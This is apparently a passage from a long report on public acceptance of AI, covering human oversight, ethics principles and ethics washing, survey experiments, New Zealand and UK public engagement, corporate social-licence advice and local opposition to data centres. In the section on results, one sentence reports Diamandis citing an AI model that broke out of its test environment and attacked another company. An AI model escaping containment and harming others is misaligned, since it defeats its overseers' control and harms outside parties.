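The Dutch tax case shows that Laux and colleagues were realistic to worry about a supervisor who reassures people but never changes anything. The officials reviewed the high-risk applications, but an official who isn't told why a claim was marked as suspicious has little basis for disagreeing. Ben Green, an American scholar of algorithms in government, examined 41 policies that require human oversight and argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. He warned that requiring it anyway can make a faulty algorithm look legitimate.

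One of the Norwegian participants worried that caseworkers would trust the system so completely that they stopped using their own judgement. No experiment described here has told people how often the human overrules the machine, so these experiments can't show whether token oversight reassures people as much as real oversight, though it probably does when nobody tells them the difference.

A deployer can test its human reviewers by planting known errors among the cases they check. This is a better test than publishing how often reviewers disagree with the system, because a low rate could mean either that the system is excellent or that the reviewers approve everything. Reviewers who catch 45 of 50 planted errors are providing real oversight. If they catch only 5, the deployer should stop telling the public that a human checks every case.

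Appeals can also reassure people without fixing the fault. Everyone with a Robodebt notice could go to a tribunal, and those who did often won, but Centrelink kept using the same method on everyone else. Successful appeals protect other people only if somebody notices the pattern and acts on it. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its important social security rulings, and that the welfare agency bring such cases to senior officials' attention.

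## Ethics: stated principles, purpose and public benefit

Fairness, accountability and transparency concern how a system works and who answers for it. "Ethics", which Microsoft's researchers added to the list, ought to cover what the system is for and who gains from it. Patients might object to hospital software whose purpose is to sell their scans, even if it treats every group equally, explains each result and leaves a named doctor to answer for its mistakes. In practice, "ethics" usually refers to principles that a company or government publishes.

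A deployer can have stated principles, a good purpose or public benefit without having the others. A company could publish admirable principles and build a gambling app that follows them. A charity with no written principles could run a program that finds cancers early. A different owner could profit from the same program while charging full price to the patients whose records trained it.

Published principles often leave out purpose and benefit. *AI-Ethics by Design* (Kieslich, Keller and Starke, 2021) cites a review of 84 guidelines, most of them from Western democracies. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half, but only 41 guidelines mentioned doing good. The paper also cites Thilo Hagendorff, who compared 22 guidelines and found accountability, privacy and fairness in 80 percent of them. Hagendorff pointed out that these principles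 are the easiest to express mathematically, so the lists may reflect what engineers can measure as much as what the public cares about.

### How people weigh the principles

Kieslich and colleagues studied which principles matter most to people when a system cannot satisfy them all. In March 2021 they surveyed 1,204 German adults online and analysed 1,099 of the responses. Participants read a short description of software that looks for tax fraud, then rated eight versions of it from 1 to 7. Each version had a green tick for each principle it met and a red cross for each one it did not. The researchers calculated how much each tick added to the average rating.

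| Principle | What a tick meant | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | The tax authority bears full responsibility for damage from false accusations | 0.80 |
| Fairness | The system does not systematically disadvantage any group | 0.66 |
| Privacy | The system uses only the data it needs, and nobody uses them for anything else | 0.66 |
| Security | Protection against hackers is always up to date | 0.66 |
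| Accuracy | The system makes almost no errors | 0.64 |
| Explainability | Anyone the system flags gets an explanation they can understand | 0.57 |
| Machine autonomy | The system identifies suspicious cases without human supervision | 0.32 |

Kieslich and colleagues concluded that Germans find the principles about equally important, with accountability slightly ahead and machine autonomy behind.

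The experiment's design makes "equally important" hard to interpret. One version of the system met all seven principles and averaged about 5.3 points. The others each met three and averaged about 2.8. Suppose a participant rates the perfect system 6 and every other system 2. Each principle is met by the perfect version and three others, so the versions that meet it average (6 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 4 = 3, and the versions that don't meet it average 2. Every principle therefore appears to add one point, although the ratings show only that this participant wants all seven. The largest group, 31 percent of the sample, answered almost exactly like this. Nobody rated a system that met five or six principles, so we don't know how much ratings would fall if a system missed only one or two.

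The perfect version also had a tick for working without human supervision, which seems to conflict with the evidence that people want a human involved. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to be less biased than a tax inspector. Some participants may also simply have liked a full row of green ticks. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), a later choice experiment, added icons because ethical principles can be difficult to understand, but participants who rely on icons may not think hard about the principles.

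The averages also hide a real disagreement. Kieslich and colleagues sorted participants into five groups with similar preferences. One group, 15 percent of the sample, cared most about security, privacy and accountability, and another 15 percent cared most about fairness and accuracy. The version that was accountable, private and secure got 4.7 from the security-minded group and 2.4 from the fairness-minded one. The version that was accountable, fair and accurate got 3.0 and 4.5. Across the whole sample both versions averaged 3.1. (The number of groups was partly a matter of convenience, since eleven would also have fitted the data.)

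Another 24 percent of the sample hardly cared which principles a system met. This figure is probably too low, because the researchers had excluded 104 people who gave all eight versions the same rating. If those people were indifferent rather than inattentive, the share is about 31 percent. Kieslich and colleagues worry that companies will skimp on principles that much of the public does not demand, since meeting them costs money.

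The indifferent group was also among the least favourable to AI, supporting its use in an average of 3.7 of 14 areas of life. The fairness-minded group, which trusted AI most, supported it in 5.2. If this pattern holds generally, a deployer that meets every principle will mostly please people who already favoured AI.

Participants in the experiment had no reason to doubt the ticks that marked which principles a system met. When a real company publishes its principles, readers have to decide whether to believe its claims about itself. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much a published list would increase public acceptance.

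### Ethics washing

Critics call it "ethics washing" when an organisation uses principles to improve its image or avoid regulation, without letting them restrict what it does. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics in such cases as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". According to Times Higher Education, Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who called trustworthy AI nonsense, told European university leaders that companies were cultivating ethical debates to "delay, postpone, avoid" regulation.

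*Why Talking About Ethics Is Not Enough* (de Oliveira and Ruiz, 2021) summarises, for financial technology firms, several ways of misusing ethics that the philosopher Luciano Floridi has distinguished. In "ethics shopping", a company justifies what it already does by picking suitable principles from the many available lists, more than 70 of which appeared in 2017 and 2018. In "bluewashing", it advertises its concern for ethics but changes nothing. In "ethics lobbying", it points to its own code to delay a law or weaken enforcement. Bluewashing makes people's perceptions of a company a less reliable guide to its conduct. Lobbying does more lasting damage because it also holds back the outside enforcement that could correct those perceptions.

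The best-documented case is the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a group of 52 experts, including Metzinger, spent nine months writing. The draft had included "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Ursula Pachl, a consumer advocate in the group, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed Digitaleurope, a lobby whose members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, declined to comment, according to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*. The final version also dropped a section on the long-term risks of AI. Metzinger (2019) complained in slides for the European Parliament that industry dominated the guidelines and that no "non-negotiable" red lines remained.

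This account comes from two members who lost an argument. In an article reprinted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text on the subject in the world. Two years after the guidelines, the Commission proposed the AI Act, which banned some practices outright and so restored red lines in a form that courts can enforce. If the companies hoped that guidelines would replace a law, they failed, though they may have gained some time.

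Hagendorff is more pessimistic about guidelines in general. An early version of the comparison, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), asks whether guidelines change what happens in practice and answers, "No, most often not." Ethics cannot enforce its own demands, which is one reason companies find it attractive. Voluntary commitments also give lawmakers an excuse to delay legislation.

Defenders of AI ethics principles usually argue that a public commitment gives critics something to enforce. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) argues that civil society can hold a company to principles it has published, and that employees can threaten to leave if it violates them. It adds that principles will be more effective if a board can make binding interpretations of them, and less effective if they are mainly a public relations tool. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) acknowledges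 that some people call the principles "toothless", but argues that they provoke useful criticism and have played a fundamental role in the development of European and American regulation.

In 2018, after thousands of its employees had protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that commitment in February 2025. Because the principles were public, journalists and campaigners could show exactly what had been removed, but they had no way to make Google keep its commitment.

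Critics can also do more with a precise promise than with a vague one. Google's 2018 principles included "be socially beneficial", and it would be hard to prove that the company had broken that promise. In the German experiment, the principle that counted most was a specific commitment that the tax authority would bear the cost of damage from false accusations. This commitment resembles the returns policy of O'Neill's sock shop, and a taxpayer could take it to court.

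A further objection would hold even if companies kept every promise. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) argues that discussing the "ethics" of AI instead of its "politics" narrows debate. A company's list of principles mostly guides engineers on how to build a system well, and can easily omit the political questions of whether anyone should build it and who should profit.

### The case for results

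Some in the industry think this attention to principles is misplaced. They believe people accept what visibly helps them, whether or not its maker is principled.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, gave the best-known version of the argument that AI needs to benefit the public to keep its social licence. He was speaking with Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), he warned that the industry would "quickly lose even the social permission" to spend energy, a scarce resource, on generating tokens, the small units of text that language models produce. He said that keeping this permission depended on AI improving health, education, public services and the competitiveness of businesses of every size.

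IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future* reports a June essay in which Nadella feared that a few AI models would absorb the expertise of whole industries, which would then be sold back to them. He wrote that there was "no societal permission" for a future that "hollows out entire industries", and compared the danger to the way globalisation left towns and trades behind. He told an interviewer that month that AI companies could not announce the end of white-collar work while demanding all the power they wanted for data centres.

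Nadella's January warning concerns how much good AI does, and the June warning concerns who benefits. AI could satisfy the January concern but not the June one if, for example, it improved the nation's health but destroyed the livelihoods of half its accountants.

Nadella has a commercial interest in both warnings. The Next Web's *Microsoft's Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* points out that Microsoft sells cheaper models that compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it is itself one of the largest concentrations of AI power. In an earlier interview with Fortune, Nadella said that knowing Microsoft had made a small business more productive "gives me license to operate", but a chief executive cannot infer a social licence from the merits of his own products.

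In August, the investor Peter Diamandis asked his followers on X how technology companies could regain trust (Diamandis, 2026, *Tech's Trust Problem Is a Product Problem*). The most popular answer was to deliver results in health, housing, education and the cost of living, "Not safety pledges." Diamandis agreed. He cited a figure that 71 percent of Americans oppose a data centre in their own community, and said their objection was economic and that "Nobody cares about alignment", meaning the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

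The followers of one technology investor are a poor sample of the public, and the 71 percent figure does not show why people object. Diamandis also undermines the argument in the same article. His reasons why people stopped trusting the industry include a model that broke out of its test environment and attacked another company, and models that outsiders cannot inspect. Cheaper housing would not address these concerns about safety and openness.

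*Trust Is the Missing Ingredient in the AI Revolution*, a December 2026 opinion article by the business consultant Leibner, gives the best short reply to the results-only view. Leibner thinks people distrust the intentions of AI's leaders more than the technology, and that they judge sincerity and caring separately from competence and reliability. Good results are evidence of competence, but much weaker evidence that a company will treat people well when doing so costs money. Leibner offers no data, but this is the same distinction O'Neill drew about the schoolteacher and the minibus.

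Even judged only by results, the AI industry was in an awkward position when Nadella spoke. Angelo (2026), in *Satya Nadella's biggest AI bubble warning yet*, reports a PwC survey of chief executives in which 56 percent of companies said they had got nothing out of AI. The public is unlikely to have seen much more benefit than the companies paying for it.

### Does usefulness outweigh principle?

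Some of the evidence supports Nadella and Diamandis. Students relied on AI whose reasoning they doubted, and employees used it more even as people's trust in it fell. In Gillespie and colleagues' path model, expected benefits had the largest direct effect on acceptance.

But faith in institutions had the larger total effect in the same model. If people cared only about how they benefited, that faith should have added little once the model accounted for benefits. This is only moderate evidence that principled conduct matters to acceptance, since a general liking for AI could explain all the answers.

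The Australian mining experiment is better evidence because it randomly varied information about governance and information about jobs. The governance information raised acceptance of the mine, but the jobs information did not. A larger benefit might have raised acceptance, but if benefits were all that mattered, the jobs information should have had more effect than the governance information.

The German tax experiment also allows a rough comparison, because Kieslich and colleagues used accuracy to stand for benefit to society. Accuracy added about as much to the ratings as fairness or privacy did. It is a poor proxy, because participants never learned how much money the software would recover or what the state would do with it. But one group's answers are hard to reconcile with the view that only results matter. For 14 percent of participants, human control mattered far more than anything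 else. They gave their lowest rating, 2.8 out of 7, to the version that made almost no errors and met every other principle but worked without human supervision, and their highest, 4.6, to a supervised version without the promise of near-perfect accuracy.

Real deployers have met the same resistance. Tracing COVID-19 contacts and shortening hospital delays are plainly useful, but people still objected to Clearview AI's methods and to Palantir itself, which a better product would not have changed. When care.data failed, people also doubted whether its benefits would go to the public.

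The difference between these cases and the students' behaviour can be explained by whether the person who decides to use AI is also the person who benefits. A student who opens a chatbot gets the help and bears most of the risk herself, so its usefulness can outweigh her doubts. A taxpayer whom fraud software flags gets nothing from it, even if it saves the treasury millions. Someone living beside a data centre may use AI every day and still resent the noise, because customers everywhere share the benefits. Nadella's argument therefore explains why people use AI better than it explains why they would tolerate other people using it on them.

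As with Robodebt, a national poll could easily hide the difference between the views of people who benefit from a system and those it harms. If a fraud system saved every household €10 a year but wrongly accused one in a thousand, the other 999 would see it as a good deal, so the deployer would have to survey the wrongly accused separately.

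## How public agencies try to earn acceptance

People who need a benefit or a tax refund can get it only from the government, whereas a customer who dislikes a bank's software can move to another bank. *Re-Engineering New Zealand Government Guidance for Trustworthy AI System Delivery*, a white paper, cites the "mandatory, monopolistic nature" of government decisions as a reason for governments to take care over AI. In a November 2025 poll by the research company Kantar (2025), 53 percent of New Zealanders would have preferred to opt out of AI-driven public services altogether, though few of them can.

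It is harder for a public agency than for a firm to know whether it has a social licence. A firm that upsets people loses sales, but a welfare office has about as many claimants whether they are content or resentful. Agencies that care about acceptance therefore have to ask people for their views or set public standards for themselves.

### New Zealand's eight questions

In 2017 the Data Futures Partnership, an independent group that the New Zealand government appointed and funded, published guidelines for any organisation that uses personal data. Thousands of people had rated imaginary uses of data by how much benefit they saw and how far they trusted the arrangement. The partnership and the research group Toi Āria also held 27 face-to-face workshops, according to Toi Āria's *Our Data, Our Way*. The Data Futures Partnership's *A Path to Social Licence* (2017) lists the eight questions that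 mattered most to people:

1. What does the organisation want the data for?
2. Who gains from this use, and how?
3. Which people and organisations will handle the data?
4. How does the organisation guard against leaks and misuse?
5. Could anyone tell whose data they are?
6. Can people check their own records and have mistakes put right?
7. Do people get to give or refuse permission?
8. Might the organisation sell the data?

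An organisation assesses itself at every step. It answers these questions, shows the answers to everyone affected, and decides whether it is offering enough value, protection and choice. If not, it reconsiders the plan. If so, it looks for signs that answers alone will not be enough, such as sensitive information, serious effects on people's lives, or a substantial effect on Māori or disadvantaged communities. If it finds any, it should think carefully about consulting those communities and be willing to change the plan.

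In May 2026 New Zealand's Parliament allowed the Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits, to approve automated systems to "make any decision, exercise any power" under specified parts of the welfare law, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). The ministry said it would not use generative AI such as ChatGPT. *Modernising our processes*, from the ministry's benefits service, Work and Income, describes a plan to automate more decisions that follow fixed rules.

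The ministry can easily answer the questions about use and benefit, because automation should reduce duplicated work and shorten waits. It has no good answer on consent, because claimants who refuse to share their details will probably get no money. The guidelines allow an organisation to demand data that a service strictly needs if it is open about doing so. They also advise anyone using an algorithm to explain which data it uses, disclose whether staff review its results, and let people contest them.

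Benefit decisions involve sensitive information, affect people's lives seriously and fall mostly on people with little money, so under the guidelines the ministry was meant to consider active consultation. The government instead took the bill through under urgency, skipping the select committee, where the public can comment (Crimp, *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions*). The public had been able to comment on an earlier bill that also widened the use of automated decisions. In a submission on that bill, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2025) asked for a review of the ministry's standard for automated decisions before any expansion.

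A year after the launch, the team that wrote the guidelines began asking organisations how useful they had been, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Seeking feedback on the NZ Guidelines for Trusted Data Use*. A revised edition, *Guidelines for Trusted Data Use in Aotearoa New Zealand*, followed in 2021. It is unclear whether any agency dropped a use of data because its answers to the guidelines' questions were not good enough.

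The guidelines could also be criticised for treating Māori as one more affected community. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, argued that they should recognise a separate "cultural licence", because Māori have distinct rights as partners to the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. The published version acknowledged the Treaty and promised a companion document on Māori data. The network's demand resembles free, prior and informed consent more than a social licence, since it rests on the rights of an identifiable people rather than on how comfortable the general public feels.

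### The Algorithm Charter

In July 2020 Stats NZ, New Zealand's national statistics agency, launched the *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand*, which government agencies could choose to sign. Signatories promise to explain how algorithms inform decisions, bring a Māori perspective into their design, consult the people affected, and manage bias in the data. They also promise regular peer review, a contact for questions, and a way to challenge decisions. The charter deliberately leaves "algorithm" undefined and concentrates on uses that could do serious harm, because a simple formula can hurt people as much as a complex one.

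The consulting firm Taylor Fry interviewed 25 agencies and experts for the New Zealand government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021), which assessed the charter's first year. Its findings are the best evidence in this section of agencies changing what they do. Some set up ethics committees or hired staff, some chose a simpler, less accurate model because people could oversee it more easily, and some began asking suppliers about bias. The reviewers could not credit the charter with every change because other government policies encouraged similar changes, but they thought most of the algorithm lists that agencies had put online would not exist without it.

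Most of the 27 signatories had only counted their algorithms and rated the risks. Agencies rated their own risks, and some suspected others of understating theirs. One agency that made sophisticated use of algorithms had not signed because it feared the cost of complying, so the charter did not cover an agency where it could have mattered a good deal. The review's terms of reference excluded outcomes and the charter's voluntary nature, so the review can't show whether the charter increased trust in the government. Some interviewees doubted that it could while hardly anyone knew which algorithms agencies used.

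Progress since then has been slow. *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, a chapter of the same white paper, sorts the reviewers' practical suggestions into seven groups and counts two as complete. In December 2025, a search of every signatory's website for the word "algorithm" found one full list, from the Ministry of Justice. The 2021 reviewers had also mentioned one from the police, so either it was gone or the search missed it. No agency had published a completed algorithm impact assessment, two years after the government issued a toolkit for writing them. Canada, by contrast, requires its federal agencies to publish theirs. The Open Government Partnership's *Transparency and Accountability of Government Algorithm Use* rated New Zealand's later promise to support the charter as low in ambition, with moderate early results.

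New Zealand's public bodies reported 545 uses of AI in 2026, up from 272 in the previous count, although fewer bodies replied (New Zealand government, *2026 cross-agency AI survey*). The government's current *Public Service Artificial Intelligence Framework* includes a strand of work called "Social Licence", which is meant to find out how to build public trust and "worker engagement". The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment worked against this aim when it asked staff for input on an AI policy, then abandoned the policy in March 2026 without telling them. Staff had raised concerns about governance, risk assessments and Māori control of data, according to official documents reported in Pennington (2026), *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*.

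Public trust has barely changed. The share of New Zealanders who regard the public sector's use of data as legitimate rose from 57 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, according to Transparency International New Zealand's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions*. The 2025 survey had about 2,000 respondents. If the 2023 survey was about as large, the margin of error on the change is about 3 points, so the true figure may not have changed. In the Kantar poll, 55 percent were comfortable with agencies using AI, but only 5 percent were strongly confident that agencies would use it responsibly. Only 4 percent felt well informed about it, so the charter is unlikely to have reassured many people directly.

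### How a deliberation works

Agencies can also give a small group of people time to learn about a proposal and debate it. In a citizens' jury, a group chosen to resemble the population hears evidence, usually over several days, and writes recommendations. A public dialogue is less structured and need not end in a verdict. The University of Cambridge's ai@cam held dialogues in Cambridge and Liverpool in September 2024 about what AI might do for policing, education, energy and health. Deliberative polling adds a questionnaire before and after the discussion so organisers can see which opinions changed.

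Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, used deliberative polling in 2025 to test Consult, a tool made by a technical team inside the British government. Consult uses a large language model to sort the public's replies to government consultations into themes, and officials decide which themes to use. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* describes the procedure:

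1. An outside expert assessed the tool against a standard list of risks, using information from its developers.
2. Nesta turned the assessment into short videos. An AI expert and the developers checked the scripts for accuracy and balance.
3. A recruitment agency found 144 adults who broadly matched the population in age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and social class. Nesta paid them £70 to take part online or £90 in person.
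4. They met in 18 small groups for three and a half hours each. They learned what AI is, then how officials analyse consultations now, then how Consult works and what could go wrong. Facilitators led nine discussions of 5 to 12 minutes.
5. Participants rated the tool and picked the safeguards that mattered most to them. Nesta summarised the results on a label for officials who might adopt it.

At the end, 60 percent felt positive about the tool and 18 percent felt negative. A smaller share, 42 percent, were comfortable with its risks, and 34 percent were not. More than three-quarters still worried that people could manipulate the model after hearing what the developers planned to do about it. Eighty-five percent placed human oversight among the three most important safeguards.

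Participants also disliked the government's dependence on an American supplier, much as many patients objected to Palantir. One said, "OpenAI should have nothing to do with providing services to the government." Most groups accepted the tool anyway, and Nesta advised the government to "explore" other models. It also recommended strengthening protection against manipulation, counting maintenance costs, telling the public when officials use Consult, and monitoring whether fewer people respond to consultations as a result.

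The developers accepted the recommendations. They planned to have people attack the system to find its weaknesses, and to publish more about its costs. But they kept OpenAI's model, which had made many participants uneasy, because it had performed best, and replied that they were already testing others. They wrote that the exercise had confirmed many of their decisions were "on the right lines". The participants probably reinforced some plans and may have added others.

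### Checking whether the public is ready

Nesta calls this procedure an assessment of "social readiness" and wants it to become standard before agencies adopt AI tools. Its second trial, in September and October 2025, looked at Magic Notes, a tool from the British company Beam that records a social worker's meeting with a client and drafts a summary. The social worker is supposed to correct the summary before filing it. Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* reports the views of 101 members of the public and 36 people who were receiving social care.

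The tool was more popular than Consult. Among the public, 83 percent felt positive about it and 72 percent were comfortable with its risks, perhaps because only 13 percent were satisfied with existing social care. Among people receiving care, 75 percent felt positive. Participants worried most that the tool would mishear strong accents and that overworked social workers would not check its summaries. They wanted managers to make spot checks, care users to help test the tool, and councils to have a clear procedure for clients who refuse to be recorded.

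Beam welcomed all the recommendations and promised new training and more involvement of clients, although it was already working on much of this. Its reply on consent was less reassuring, because it said that many social workers dictate their notes to the tool after the meeting when recording is inappropriate. A client who has refused to be recorded might therefore still have AI write up her case. Beam also cannot accept recommendations on behalf of the councils, which would have to make the spot checks.

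Trust rose in both trials. Before the Consult sessions, 34 percent of participants agreed that they trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly, and afterwards 45 percent did. In the Magic Notes sessions the figure rose from 46 to 58 percent. Each rise amounts to about 16 people. Nobody knows how long the effect lasted. There was also no comparison group that was paid to discuss something else, so spending a pleasant, paid afternoon in discussion may itself have raised trust. The participants had also seen tools whose developers had volunteered for scrutiny, so they learned little about public bodies that would not.

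A larger problem is that the other 50 million or so adults in Britain did not attend. In a survey of 2,050 of them that Nesta published in December 2025, 40 percent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. Support for AI was 38 percent in the health service, 29 percent in social care and 28 percent in policing. Asked what mattered more in deciding whether to introduce an AI tool, 46 percent chose public support and 18 percent chose saving money. Just over half wanted the government to consult the public first, while 20 percent would leave the decision to experts.

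According to Nesta's announcement, 41 percent thought AI was "dangerous and should not be used in the public sector". Kathy Peach, who runs the Nesta centre that commissioned the survey, describes the same 41 percent in *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision* as thinking it "dangerous or unproven". Unlike someone who thinks AI should not be used, someone who thinks it unproven has not refused it and might accept it after a good trial.

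Peach argues that the technology may be ready but the social licence is missing, and that the government's plans will fail without public support. Magic Notes fits that argument poorly. More than 100 councils were already piloting it when Nesta's participants met, and Social Enterprise UK reports that 65,000 people in over 200 organisations now use it. The public's low opinion of AI in social care has not prevented this, probably because most people don't know that their council uses such a tool.

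### Australia's surveys

Some governments have tried to measure what people think. The Australian government commissioned two surveys on how AI might affect the trustworthiness of public services. One used a panel of 5,039 people, weighted to match the population. The other was open to anyone and drew 135 responses, so it is more useful for understanding people's reasons than for estimating how many share them.

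The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Summary of survey results* shows why it helps to ask people about specific uses of AI instead of AI in general. While 42 percent trusted agencies to use AI responsibly to speed up services, only 29 percent trusted them to use it for personalised advice and service, and 34 percent distrusted them. Personalised services also ranked last among ten factors that might affect people's trust, with about a third calling them very important. Protecting personal information ranked first, at 73 percent, followed by openness about how and where agencies use AI, at 67 percent. An agency seeking public acceptance would therefore do better to put privacy and openness ahead of personalised services.

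People who said they knew more about AI also trusted the government's use of it more. Among those who said they knew AI very well, 70 percent trusted agencies to use it for faster services, compared with 12 percent of those who said they knew nothing about it. Teaching people about AI may not make them trust it, though. Trust was 58 percent among people aged 18 to 24 and 27 percent among those over 65, so if younger people also know more about AI, age explains part of the link between knowledge and trust. The summary also doesn't include any test of whether teaching people changes their minds.

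The government designed these briefings to inform later decisions, not to recommend any, so the surveys did not commit any agency to change its plans. Australian agencies must now publish statements about their use of AI, which at least matches what the public said it wanted, though many are hard to find. A single round of questions cannot show whether trust changed. The government could find out by repeating the questions after a policy change, preferably with separate results for people who have dealt with an automated service.

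### Asking after the decision

Several groups of Nesta's participants thought the discussions would have meant more if councils had held them before adopting Magic Notes. An agency that consults people after it has decided may be managing their opinions instead of learning from them. Peach describes the process as "helping people to overcome initial concerns", which is also a goal of public relations.

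The objection is strong but does not apply equally everywhere. An exercise meant only to produce good publicity would be unlikely to report that a third of participants were uncomfortable with Consult's risks. Agencies can also ask too early. The Cambridge and Liverpool dialogues took place before there was a particular tool to judge, so participants had no specific plan to change. The Magic Notes groups relied heavily on results that only a pilot could provide, such as the finding that 93 percent of social workers valued the tool and wanted to keep it. The best time to ask is probably after a small trial and before a large contract, and Magic Notes was well past that point.

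In the cases described here, engagement changed a scheme when the people running it could easily make the change themselves and had agreed to reply in public. Consult's developers controlled the software and answered participants' concerns in writing. Agencies that signed the Algorithm Charter could publish a list without asking anyone's permission. Engagement had little effect where nobody had to reply. New Zealand's Digital Council, an advisory body, used focus groups to study automated decisions, but the government shelved the report and dissolved the council.

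None of these exercises stopped a scheme. Patients' objections stopped care.data and the courts stopped Robodebt, so engagement seems to work better for adjusting a system that people broadly tolerate than for refusing one they don't. Scotland's panel on health data comes closer to giving the public the power to refuse, because members of the public sit on the body that examines each application.

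If an agency wanted "no" to be a possible outcome of its consultation, it would have to decide beforehand what result would count as "no". Nesta set no pass mark, and it concluded on both labels that the ratings "suggest overall public satisfaction" with the tool, although 72 percent were comfortable with the risks of Magic Notes and only 42 percent with those of Consult.

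## How firms try to earn acceptance

Firms can lose sales, staff or building permits when people turn against them, so some pay for advice on winning acceptance. *Why AI Needs a Social License* (Candelon, Charme di Carlo and Mills, 2022) offers such advice and was written for the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which sells advice of this kind. The MIT Sloan Management Review article discussed earlier is a shorter version. Both rely on anecdotes, and one of the model cases in the longer version is BCG's own software for tracking carbon emissions.

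The consultants argue mainly that "responsible AI", the principles developers follow to keep a system fair and safe, will not win acceptance alone. Some of their examples support this poorly. Amazon thought its program for rating job applicants was fair, but the program had learned from a decade of mostly male applications and marked down CVs that mentioned women's colleges. This shows that a company failed to make its system fair, not that people would refuse a fair one. A better example is the suggestion, early in the pandemic, that the European Union merge its patient databases to speed up the search for a cure. Policymakers could not tell whether the benefits would justify the loss of privacy, and the idea went no further.

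Candelon and colleagues say a social licence has three requirements. People must see that the system is fair and that the company can explain it (responsibility), agree that the advantages at least match the disadvantages (benefit), and trust the company to handle data properly and answer for what its system decides (the "social contract"). The delivery company DHL introduced software that decides which pallets to load on top of others in its planes. At first it did worse than experienced staff, but later it saved many pallets from damage and sped up the work, and the staff grudgingly accepted it.

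The advice on whose wishes to satisfy is that a company should find the lowest conditions its least influential stakeholders will accept and treat those as the floor, then treat the highest expectations of its most influential stakeholders as the ceiling. At DHL the floor was that the software would help employees without replacing them, and the ceiling was the largest possible return to shareholders. This may be a realistic account of how companies bargain, but under it people get good terms because they have influence, whether or not they bear the burdens.

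All seven recommended steps are things the company does itself, such as explaining costs and benefits, building in a human override, retraining staff and helping governments write regulations, and none gives outsiders the power to say no. The consultants also blame the protests over England's A-level algorithm on a lack of transparency, although Ofqual had published its method in detail and pupils objected to their grades.

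*Establishing a Social Licence for FinTech* (Aitken, Toreini and colleagues, 2020), an academic paper, examines what a social licence would require of financial technology firms, which use data and AI in banking, lending and payments. It notes that although the idea came from private industry, people writing about data had applied it mostly to public bodies such as health services. Financial firms would need to do technical work on how robust, fair and explainable their systems are and on tracing where the data came from. They would also need to build lasting relationships of trust and engage with people who are not their customers.

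The hardest demand for firms to meet is to consult everyone their AI affects. A lender's model affects the people it turns down, and perhaps people who never apply because they expect to be rejected. The lender has no commercial reason to consult them, and a start-up with 20 employees can hardly consult the whole country. Aitken and colleagues therefore ask whether the duty should fall on individual firms or on the industry, but leave the question open. They also leave open what the public wants from such firms, because hardly anyone had studied it. *In pursuit of socially-minded data-intensive innovation in banking* (Aitken, Ng and colleagues, 2021) reports focus groups on banking that some of the same researchers later ran.

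### Data centres and their neighbours

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, put the industry in roughly the position of a mining company, with a fixed site and neighbours who can see it and are easy to identify. Unlike a mining company, though, a data centre operator refused by one town can try the next, which weakens any single town's bargaining position unless many towns refuse at once.

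The complaint that gets most attention from politicians is about electricity bills. American utilities usually recover the cost of new power stations and lines from all their customers. If a data centre needs a new power station, households may end up paying for part of it. If the operator then leaves, or never arrives, they may pay for a power station that nobody needs. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, cite a projection by the consulting firm ICF that residential rates will rise by 15 to 40 percent by 2030 unless regulators change how they share out these costs. (Klaus and MacCarthy wrote for the Brookings Institution, whose donors include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.)

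Residents also worry about water for cooling, the land the sites take up, and noise from cooling systems and generators, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. In return, a town may get jobs, new infrastructure and property tax. Opponents reply that the jobs are too few to be worth it, according to Axios' *Microsoft says its data centers won't burden the locals* (2026). Tax breaks are another grievance. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites an estimate that the sales tax exemption for data centres in Texas will cost the state about $3.3 billion. Ruddock also quotes a community organiser in El Paso on how this looked to rural people who were hearing that there was no money for their schools.

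### How opposition grew

Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks the disputes and sells reports on them, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects in the second quarter of 2025, more than in all the earlier quarters since 2023 combined. Klaus and MacCarthy put the total for 2025 at 48 projects or more, worth $156 billion. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion (*Q1 2026*, 2026). Active opposition groups increased from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March (Fortune, 2026).

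These totals combine cancelled projects with postponed ones, which can still go ahead. Construction delays also have causes other than opposition. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), as many as half of the world's data centres due to open in 2026 could be late, partly because of limited power and shortages of grid equipment. Developers may be willing to blame local opposition for delays caused by these shortages.

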